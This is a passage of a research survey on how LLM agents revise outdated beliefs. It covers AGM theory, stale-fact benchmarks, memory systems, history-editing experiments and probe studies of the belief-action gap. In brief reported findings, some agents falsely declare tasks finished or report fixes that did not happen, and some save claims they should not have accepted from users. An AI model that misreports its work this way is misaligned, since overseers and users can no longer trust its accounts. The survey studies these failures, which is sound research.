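New evidence helps only if the agent revises its beliefs in response. Suppose an agent has noted that a supplier delivers every Monday and has planned a month of orders around that. It then reads in an email that the supplier's only van is off the road until June. The agent has to notice that the email conflicts with the note, abandon the note and the plans that depended on it, and order differently. It can manage one of these steps and still fail at the next.

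### Giving up a belief

The standard theory of belief revision is that of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It goes by their initials, AGM. The theory treats an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ that includes everything that follows from them. *Expansion*, written $+$, adds a belief and keeps all the others. *Contraction*, written $\div$, removes a belief without asserting the opposite, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026) explains. *Revision*, written $*$, accepts a new belief $\varphi$ that may contradict old ones, and it combines the other two operations:

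$$K * \varphi = (K \div \neg\varphi) + \varphi$$

The agent first gives up whatever implies that $\varphi$ is false, then adds $\varphi$. It should give up as little as possible, a principle that the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls central to the theory. If the tea robot sees the milk on the table, it has to stop believing that the milk is in the fridge, but it has no reason to change its beliefs about the mugs. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains some of the other conditions. For example, the revised beliefs must be consistent as long as the new one could be true, and the wording of the new information must not affect the result.

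Unlike AGM, truth maintenance systems, which date from work by Jon Doyle in 1979, record why an agent believes something. They drop a belief when its last reason is gone. If the robot believes that the milk is cold only because it is in the fridge, it stops believing the milk is cold once it stops believing the milk is in the fridge.

AGM fits LLM agents imperfectly because it assumes that the agent always accepts new information, and because its original rules barely constrain how a long series of revisions should fit together. An agent that reads emails and web pages can't accept everything it reads. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) therefore tests both whether an agent rejects valid updates and whether it mistakes rumours or the assistant's own inventions for valid updates.

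### Adding a line removes nothing

In AGM's terms, adding a line to an LLM agent's context is closest to expansion, because the old text stays. This does no harm when each line reports an event, since "At step 4 the milk was in the fridge" remains true after somebody moves the milk.

A line such as "we have cold milk" is riskier. It states a conclusion as a present fact, without a date or the observation behind it. If a later line reports the milk on the table, the model has to infer that the first line no longer holds. Notes and summaries consist largely of such lines. Deleting them doesn't fully solve the problem, because other notes may already contain conclusions drawn from them. The survey by Ding and colleagues concludes that researchers have studied how agents revise stored facts, but not how those revisions spread to whatever depended on the facts.

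### Facts that expire without notice

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLMs notice when a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day. Months later, the user asks how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning the commute. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which LLMs generated and human experts reviewed and edited. Each scenario places the two remarks among unrelated conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

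In some scenarios both remarks concern the same fact. A user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, like the one with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines a different one. For every scenario, Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question:

- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **A false premise:** since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
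- **An ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

An LLM judge decided whether each answer took the change into account, and it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second for changes that undermine a different fact.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
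|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

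Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old fact, it mostly answered as if the fact were still true. Some of that gap may be due to politeness. For example, someone with a broken leg can still want a bike maintenance plan, but an answer that gives one without mentioning the leg probably counts as a failure. A few of the expected conclusions are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot and the assistant is expected to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

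The best model missed more than a third of the changes even on the ordinary requests, which are the most realistic test. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, and the study included no Claude model, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current agents would do.

Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen models. The models paid little attention to the earlier conversation while processing the later one, but clearly attended to both while processing the question. Correct answers to ordinary requests tended to go with relatively more attention to the later conversation. This fits the evidence that transformers work out a state when they need it instead of updating it as they read. If so, whether a model uses the old fact or the new one depends partly on how the question is worded.

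### Finding the new fact and still using the old one

An agent can still answer incorrectly when its memory system loads the right facts into the context. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems in the study, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but 56.1% of the answers in those cases were wrong. For questions with false premises, 99% were wrong.

One problem was that the search results for direct questions put the old fact first 88.2% of the time and the new one first 5.2% of the time. A search for similar text tends to rank the remark about cycling first when the question is about cycling. The other problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark. It found the old fact among the three closest entries 60.5% of the time, but selected only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both facts then stayed in memory with equal status.

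CUPMem, the researchers' own system, settles the conflict when the new remark arrives:

1. An LLM extracts possible changes to the user's situation from the conversation.
2. The system looks for stored facts that the change could affect, including facts of a different kind. For an injury, it also looks at travel habits.
3. An LLM decides whether to keep each of these facts, mark it as out of date, replace it or mark the present value as unknown.
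4. When the user asks something, the model treats only the facts still marked as active as current, and the system blocks premises that it has marked as invalid.

The "unknown" label works like contraction in AGM, because it lets the system stop relying on an old fact before it has a new one. With CUPMem, GPT-4o mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Almost all of this lead comes from requests with false premises. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o mini scored well below Gemini, which had no memory system. So CUPMem made a weak model good at recognising outdated facts, but not nearly as good at planning around them. The same team designed the benchmark and the system, although it fixed the system's categories before the evaluation and developed them separately from the benchmark's categories.

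### Remembering a correction without following it

Sometimes the user states a correction, and the agent only has to follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real work with coding agents in which a user had corrected an agent's behaviour, for example by telling it to clean up temporary files before finishing. They built 19 new tasks where 29 such corrections applied, left the corrections out of the task descriptions, and gave six models access to them in different ways.

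| What the agent had | Corrections followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in the context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the context | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and automatic checks | 70.1% |

Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, so the agents weren't simply overlooking the right rule in a long list. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, and others treated the rule as less important than finishing the job. The checks did help, but they test the agent's work against the rule from outside and can send it back for revision, so the last row is evidence for checking rather than for a better way to write rules down. With only 29 corrections, the exact percentages could easily shift.

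In the full TellOnce system, an LLM turns each correction into a rule, works out when the rule applies and compares it with existing rules. The system removes a rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it. In tests with simulated users on the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 93.0% of applicable preferences with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce, while its task scores stayed about the same.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases where an old preference still influences an agent's answer after an update, though it no longer determines the answer. Editing the memory itself may therefore be safer than adding a correction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that save claims they should not have accepted from a user. Two turns of explicit editing reduced later failures to about 30%, close to the level in a comparison condition where the claim stayed within a single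 session. A firm instruction not to save the claim worked about as well.

### A false goal in *Pokémon*

A false entry can last especially long if the agent uses it to decide what to do next. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue* in a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness replaced the log of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Gemini also kept a list of goals, which stayed in its context.

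At several points Gemini decided that it had to bring a guard some tea. The tea exists only in later remakes of the game, so the idea presumably came from the model's weights. When such a mistake got into the list of goals, Gemini became "fixated on achieving impossible or irrelevant goals", according to the report quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025). Google calls this context poisoning.

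*The Compliance Trap* (2026) divides such failures into three required steps: a misleading memory changes an action, the change survives later observations, and the agent fails to recover. Gemini's searches for tea failed repeatedly, but a failed search is weak evidence that an item doesn't exist. The goal also came with no reason that Gemini could have checked.

Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play for hallucinations. It saw the same context as the first, so it could catch claims that contradicted the game data there, but it was poorly equipped to catch false beliefs that both copies had learned in training. Google reports that instructing the model to play as if it had never seen the game plausibly reduced hallucinations. Google also reports, as an anecdotal observation, that the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well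 beyond 100,000 tokens. This resembles self-conditioning, although the repeated actions were not necessarily errors.

### Checking before acting

Gemini had no easy way to check whether tea existed, but agents can check many other beliefs by looking. Each look takes time, so the agent has to choose. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, a companion to their study of state collapse, propose a method called EnvProbe. The agent keeps a list of facts about the environment, and before each action it gives every fact $i$ a score:

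$$\rho_i(t) = c_i + d_i(t) + s_i(t) + u_i(t)$$

Here $c_i$ is the fact's importance to the task, $d_i$ is how directly the proposed action depends on it, $s_i$ grows with the estimated time since the last check, and $u_i$ is the agent's reported uncertainty. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it uses one step to read the true value, corrects its list and plans again.

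In a simulated task with interdependent tools, agents using EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of the facts right, compared with 31.3% for agents that checked at regular intervals. The difference was smaller in two spatial environments, where things can change without the agent's involvement (34.1% against 30.3%). All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and even those using EnvProbe were wrong about most of the state.

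The agent's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which facts were wrong. Leaving uncertainty out of the score raised the accuracy of the agent's beliefs in the tool task to 48.8%. One reason is that an agent that checks only what it doubts never catches errors it is confident about. But leaving out uncertainty also lowered the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%, because checks used up steps that the agent needed for the task.

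The abstract claims a substantial improvement over agents that never check, but the main results compare EnvProbe with agents that check at regular intervals. In a comparison in the spatial environments, agents that never checked ended with more facts right (38.7%) than agents that checked whatever they were unsure about (35.2%). The study therefore supports choosing what to check based on what the next action depends on, but it doesn't establish how much checking helps overall.

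The same data show an exception to Song and Cai's earlier finding that an agent's state usually goes wrong before its actions do. In the tool task, actions failed first in 50.4% of the runs they analysed, because a single wrong prerequisite can make an action impossible while most of the agent's list is still correct.

### A correct record of an incorrect world

Checking makes the record more accurate, but a harness can also change the record without changing the environment, for instance by removing an agent's mistakes from its history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents mid-task and saved both the history and the exact state of the environment, then changed one of the two and let another model, the receiver, continue. Because they could restore the same moment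 repeatedly, they could compare different versions of the history while keeping the environment the same.

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills the slots of a plan, such as a week's meals, by looking up the right value for each. The researchers selected 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every moment once with each of four versions of the history, for a total of 2,552 runs. Every run began with the wrong value in the plan. The researchers measured recovery, the share of the next two or three empty or wrong slots that held the right value at the end.

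| History that the receiver saw | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, including the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a truthful note naming the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten, so that the agent seems to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The empty note controlled for the effect of adding any message. It had the same role, position and length as the truthful note and made no measurable difference. The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty one (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 18.0). The rewritten history lowered recovery by 6.4 points (4.0 to 8.9) compared with the original history, even though it contained the same correct value as the truthful note. If receivers simply copied values they could see, the rewritten history should have raised recovery.

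The loss may occur partly because receivers use the history to decide what work remains and don't return to a slot that it marks as done. That wouldn't account for 4.1 of the 6.4 points, which came from slots that the edit never mentioned. Pakhomov and colleagues say they have no mechanism for that part of the loss.

Most of the gain from the truthful note came from giving the agent the right value. About three quarters of the gain was on the slot that the note named. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the right value kept most of the benefit, while a note that only pointed out the mistake had no clear effect. A harness in ordinary use rarely has the right value, so it could seldom write the note that worked, though it can always rewrite the history to look correct.

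The comparison between the note and the rewritten history has weaknesses. The note came from the user, whereas the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action. Earlier studies found that older models catch errors more readily when they seem to come from the user. The note also implied that work remained. Runs were limited to 24 steps, and 80% of runs with the rewritten history reached that limit, compared with 60% of runs with the truthful note. The limit probably didn't cause the difference between the two edits, though, because a 26-point gap had already appeared after six steps. For the 47 moments where the score didn't include the wrong slot, the researchers found no clear difference between the edits.

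### A receipt for something that never happened

The second experiment varied the world as well. AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, such as email, which an agent operates by writing code. In each of 65 kinds of task, the researchers stopped an agent just after its first successful change to an app's data. They either kept the app's message that the change had succeeded or replaced it with an error message. Independently, they either left the change in the database or removed it. The same two receivers continued from all four combinations, for 1,040 runs. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

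| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Receivers did about equally well whenever the message was true, at 45% and 49%. A false report of success cost them 17 points and a false report of failure 10. The effect of the message therefore depended on the world, and Pakhomov and colleagues measure this dependence by subtracting one effect from the other:

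$$I = (49 - 38) - (28 - 45) \approx 27$$

The 97.5% confidence interval is 14 to 42 points. A receiver that ignored its history and checked the database would not show this dependence.

However, the receivers often found out when a success message was false, though not often enough to make up the loss. When the history reported success but the change was missing, they repeated the request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was present. A false report of failure can lead an agent to repeat a step that had already worked. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, and in 4% after a true success message. If the row is a payment or a message to a customer, a duplicate could be worse than an unfinished task.

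Six more models took the same test. Of the eight models in total, six showed a clearly positive dependence at the stricter confidence level and seven did at the usual 95%. The exception at 95% was GPT-4o mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs whatever the message or the database contained.

The error and success messages also differ in more than whether they are true. The error message states that no data changed, which may explain some of the duplicates, and some success messages include useful details such as an email's identifier. When the researchers again varied the record and the world independently, this time on AgentCE-Bench, they found a dependence on the record of only about 4 points. The direction of the effect looks fairly reliable, but its size evidently varies a great deal with the task.

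### Compaction, repair and handoff

Anyone designing a method to shorten an agent's history, repair it or pass it to another agent has to decide how to describe mistakes. A summary that leaves them out is shorter and easier to read, and may reduce self-conditioning. The experiments suggest that leaving out a mistake is safe only after somebody has undone it in the environment.

The coding agent that lost its own edit, for example, reported success while the old bug was still on the disk. If a summary records this as "fixed the expiry check", the next model receives a false report of success. "Edited the expiry check, last test run failed" is hardly longer and shows the next model where to look. When the harness can't determine whether a step worked, it should record the result as unknown, because false reports of failure also cause problems.

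Agents also produce false accounts of this kind on their own. In the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the 319 moments, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the plan still held a wrong value that the agent had entered. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 successful changes in the original runs were in the database, so the researchers had to create the mismatch.

Deleting a failed step isn't a reliable remedy either. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Gumaan of very small models, which were most likely to repeat a failed call when the harness deleted it and let them try again. Another option is to restore both the history and the environment to a point before the mistake, so that they match. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of rollback as the rarest capability in the research they surveyed. It also can't recall an email that the agent has already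 sent.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested individual edits, not a working compaction system. They recommend testing such a system the same way, by restoring a saved moment and comparing how well agents continue with and without the edit. This comparison is probably more informative for developers than checking a summary's accuracy, because the rewritten history in their first experiment contained only correct values.

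### Replacing a step before it runs

A harness can avoid this mismatch by catching a bad step before the agent takes it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, describe what they call task-state contamination. An agent treats an assumption as a fact, keeps a plan that the evidence has contradicted or mistakes partial progress for success, and the error then stays in its history and shapes later steps. Their system, AEWM, works like this:

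1. The agent writes its reasoning and proposes an action.
2. A second model, trained for the purpose, labels the proposal as critical, exploratory or noisy. Noisy proposals repeat earlier work, break a constraint or head in the wrong direction.
3. If the proposal is noisy, the second model writes new reasoning and a new action in its place.
4. The harness carries out the chosen action and adds only that version, with the real result, to the history.

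Removing the rejected step from the history can't hide a change in the environment, because the step never runs. But AEWM doesn't delete anything already in the history, so an earlier false assumption stays there and the agent can only argue against it in its new reasoning.

Sun and colleagues trained the second model from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first on about 52 billion tokens of agent runs and annotations, then on 120,000 selected examples. AEWM raised the average score of an agent running on the same base model from 42.2 to 48.8 across six benchmarks for web search, terminal work and software engineering. An agent on the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved from 28.5 to 41.8, but a larger model wrote some of its steps. With the stronger Qwen3.5-Plus, AEWM helped with search but did little for the other tasks.

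The researchers also tried simpler versions on three of the benchmarks.

| Version, with the 35B agent | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Agent tries again after a noisy proposal | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Agent gets AEWM's reasoning as a hint | 41.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| AEWM replaces steps at random moments | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| AEWM replaces only the action | 45.8 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
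| AEWM replaces only the reasoning | 41.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| Full AEWM | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Hints did little, which fits the finding that agents can repeat a correction and still not follow it. Replacing the reasoning as well as the action helped on all three benchmarks, as one would expect if a false assumption left in the history keeps misleading the agent. But replacing steps at random moments produced up to 44% of the full gain, so part of the benefit comes from having a well-trained second model write some of the steps. The paper shows individual cases in which AEWM corrected a false assumption, and reports that search agents then opened 10.1 distinct pages per question, up from 7.7. It doesn't measure how many false assumptions remained in the histories.

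## Does an agent act on the state it represents?

An agent can have the right state and still choose an action that doesn't fit it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three decisions in which an agent running on gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall. When asked about the same grid, the model correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. The whole grid was in the prompt, so a better memory wouldn't have helped.

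Researchers can estimate what a model has worked out about the state in three ways. They can train a probe to read a fact from the activations at the moment of choice, ask the model to report it, or infer it from the action. For example, an agent that opens the left cupboard when looking for a mug acts as if the mug were there. None of these methods is reliable alone. A probe may detect information that the model never uses. A report comes from a separate run of the model, in which the question itself may lead the model to work out the answer. An action depends on the agent's goals and habits as well as on the state.

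### Games with something to infer

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared all three in games, where the researchers know the hidden facts and can often calculate the best move. They used three kinds:

- **Matrix games.** The model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
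- **Poker.** Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The model has to infer another player's card.
- **The Chameleon.** Three of four players know a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The others have to find the player who doesn't know the word, while that player tries to guess it.

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They received the full public history and had to reply with the move alone.

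Linear probes on the last token of the prompt were more accurate than the models' reports for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the Chameleon's secret word, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

This comparison favours the probes, since they were trained on many games with the right answers, while the models answered without such training. A probe could also be doing some of the inference itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history and payoffs. In the matrix games, it did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, which is mostly a matter of counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), while the probe did much better. So the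 models had computed something about the equilibrium that a simple predictor couldn't get from the prompt.

### What the 95% figure means

The researchers then calculated the best move against the strategy decoded from the probe. This move had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of the matrix games.

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because the comparison used the probabilities the model gave to A and B, and any probability on the worse action lowers the expected payoff. Even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would seem to have room for improvement in every game. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the probe's reading pointed to the better action.

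A more useful result is that Llama's play got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play. With two actions, that means choosing the better one about two thirds of the time, when each game is weighted by the difference in payoff between the actions. Llama played badly, but not always because it failed to use a belief. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In an example from the paper, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so choosing B requires no knowledge of the opponent.

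Some of the bad play came from Llama's preference for the label A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when the same action was called B. Llama favored A even when the researchers listed B first.

Good play doesn't always require a belief that probes can read, either. In one set of games, the opponent was one of two types, and Sobotka and colleagues varied how hard the type was to infer. The probes did worst in the hardest version, yet Llama chose the best action in 94% of those games, more often than in the easiest version. The researchers suggest the model may have chosen its actions directly from the past moves and payoffs, without first inferring the opponent's type.

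### Early moves, late moves and shrinking updates

The activations didn't represent all past moves equally well. In round 15 of a matrix game, a probe on Llama quickly learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves but needed much more training to read the middle ones. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between. They didn't test that strategy, and a move that is harder to read from the activations may still influence the choice just as much.

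They also checked whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, and type $i$ plays action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$. Write $O_t$ for the odds of the first type against the second after round $t$. Under Bayes' rule, seeing action $a$ in that round should change the odds to

$$O_t = O_{t-1} \times \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

If the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, seeing an A multiplies the odds of the first type by 28/63, or 0.44. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first type falls to 31%.

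In early rounds, the beliefs that probes read from the activations followed this rule fairly well. But the correlation between the actual changes in belief and those the rule requires fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in the other two games. In Llama's matrix games, the changes were about the right size at first but later too small. Part of the shrinkage may come from the probes, because an imperfect probe's estimates shouldn't become as certain as the rule requires after many rounds. The models' reports also drifted from the rule.

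### Steering a belief and stating it

If a model uses the belief that a probe reads, changing that belief should change its move. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations, for instance to make a poker opponent's card seem higher. They then compared the model's choices with those it made in games where the card really was higher.

In matrix games, steering moved choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, steering did hardly better than chance. Steering also failed in the Chameleon, but there it relied on the crude method for reading the secret word.

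The obvious objection is that the probe's direction may be only a small part of what the model uses to choose. Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would still be a gap, because the model had an accurate estimate in a form that later layers could read and didn't make full use of it. That is a reasonable use of "gap", but it means that the model left useful information unused, which is a weaker claim than that it believed one thing and did another.

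Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and weakened Llama's preference for the letter A, but it didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs. One plausible reason is that a model told how often the opponent plays A must still calculate each action's expected payoff, and these models had to do so without writing anything down.

### A definition of the gap

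Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value that an agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, and $V(s,a)$ the value, to the agent, of the state that action $a$ leads to. If the agent takes action $a_t$, the gap is

$$R = \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,V(s,a) \;-\; \sum_s b(s)\,V(s,a_t)$$

A second quantity, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before it chooses:

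$$I = \sum_s b(s)\max_a V(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,V(s,a)$$

Their sum is the total expected loss compared with an agent that knows the state and acts on it.

Suppose a mug is in either the left or the right cupboard, and finding it is worth 10 points. The robot opens the right cupboard. The table shows the result for two different beliefs, with entropy as a measure of uncertainty.

| | 80% left, 20% right | 60% left, 40% right |
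|---|---|---|
| Expected value of opening the left cupboard | 8 | 6 |
| Expected value of opening the right cupboard | 2 | 4 |
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 6 | 2 |
| Value of perfect information, $I$ | 2 | 4 |
| Total expected loss | 8 | 6 |
| Entropy of the belief | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The robot does the same thing in both columns, but its gap is much smaller in the second because it is less sure where the mug is.

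### The gap before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues measured the gap in 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 decisions in total. In every run, the agent had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on the same 9×9 grid. At every step, the prompt contained the entire grid and whether the agent had the key, but no earlier states or actions. The study therefore tests how the agent uses a state given in the prompt and does not test whether it can remember one.

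The researchers used probes to measure the belief about the agent's position, the key and the door. They estimated the values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain an agent's choices. They measured everything twice, once when they forced the model to choose immediately and once after it had reasoned.

| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | After reasoning | States new to the probes, before reasoning | After reasoning |
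|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning lowered the gap by over 40%, but the decoded belief became less certain and less accurate. In states new to the probes, the agent's most likely position under that belief was within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues had seen a similar loss in their grid maps. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions fit the belief better without making the belief sharper.

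As the mug example suggests, a more uncertain belief can lower the gap and raise the value of information even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The table shows the same pattern. The total loss is less sensitive to such a change in belief, and it fell by only 4% in states new to the probes. Reasoning may well have improved the agent's choices, but the drop in the gap probably overstates the improvement.

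The inferred values are even weaker evidence. In held-out states, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. If the values are wrong, a sensible action can look like a loss. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the gap may have fallen partly because the second set explained the agent's choices better.

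The method can find clear preferences when they exist. In another grid, with four rooms, it predicted 96.0% of the best moves after training on best moves, but only 45.4% of the agent's moves after training on the agent's moves. The agent's choices may therefore not follow from any stable set of values of this kind. If they don't, a single number for how much value the agent loses has no clear meaning.

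### When reports beat probes

Okcu and colleagues also compared probes with reports on whether there was a wall next to the agent in each direction. Across 15 states, the reports were always right, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

This doesn't really conflict with the card and matrix games, where a model had to infer a hidden fact from a series of moves and answer immediately. A wall is written in the prompt, so the model only has to look it up once a question mentions it. If the model works out facts when it needs them, as the experiments with boxes suggest, the three collisions may have happened because it didn't check for a wall when it chose its move. In the STALE benchmark, too, models often recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly but relied on it in other answers.

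To see how reports and choices develop together, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked separately for a move and about six facts: the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong at the same time in only 14 of these cases. The preferred move went from good to bad 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

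So the model rarely changed its move because it had corrected one of these facts. But the facts are all local, so an agent can get them all right and still plan a bad route through a maze. Some of what looks like a failure to act on the state is probably bad planning.

The model usually settled on its move long before it stopped reasoning. In half of the decisions, its preferred move did not change after the first 49% of its reasoning.

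### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice, first through its reasoning text and then through its activations near the end of that text.

| Change | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision | The other decision's move gets a probability of 60–67%, the original move 13–17% |
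| Add a sentence saying that the second most likely move is correct | The model switches to that move in 62.5–100% of cases |
| Add a neutral sentence | The preferred move changes in 9.6% of cases |
| Add a direction associated with a particular move to the activations | The model switches to that move in 3.6% of cases |
| Add a random direction of the same size | The same, 3.6% |
| Replace all the activations of up to 12 tokens at one layer with those from another decision | The model switches to the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer |

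The added sentence was weakest when the model was already at least 95% sure of its eventual move. Even then it usually worked.

The text clearly has a strong influence, but the comparison with activation edits is uneven. A new sentence changes the activations at every layer, and all later tokens can attend to it. The activation edits changed one layer for a few tokens and left the rest of the reasoning in place, so the original conclusion was still available to the model. The researchers also chose the site because a probe could detect how decided the model was there, which isn't the same as which move it preferred.

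None of these edits tests whether the agent acts on its belief about the state, because the added sentence names a move and gives no new fact about the grid. A better test would insert a false fact, such as "the way up is blocked", and check whether the agent changes its route accordingly.

### Stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from mid-sized open models, because probes need access to activations. Results for stronger models are more encouraging, though they are based only on the models' reports and choices.

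Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning. Acting on its own reports would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of those with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned first, gave more accurate reports and mostly lost the preference for one letter. Their beliefs still drifted from Bayes' rule, though more slowly. The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes models act more consistently with their reports.

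Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 questions about the same case. The cases concerned kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find a hidden enemy. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision.

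For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the number predicted the answers well. It kept over 90% of its predictive power when estimated from the stated probability alone. Weaker models were less consistent and reacted to the wording. For example, they often needed to be surer of an event before acting if the question described the action as a bet, even at equivalent odds. The most capable models reacted little to such changes in wording.

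A model's decision can draw on information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. In every combination of model and medical task, the decision contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

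Both studies used single decisions with all the evidence in the prompt. They tested whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, which is possible even when the belief behind them is wrong. Neither study tested whether actions and beliefs stay consistent over a long task, which is harder.

### Getting models to use what they encode

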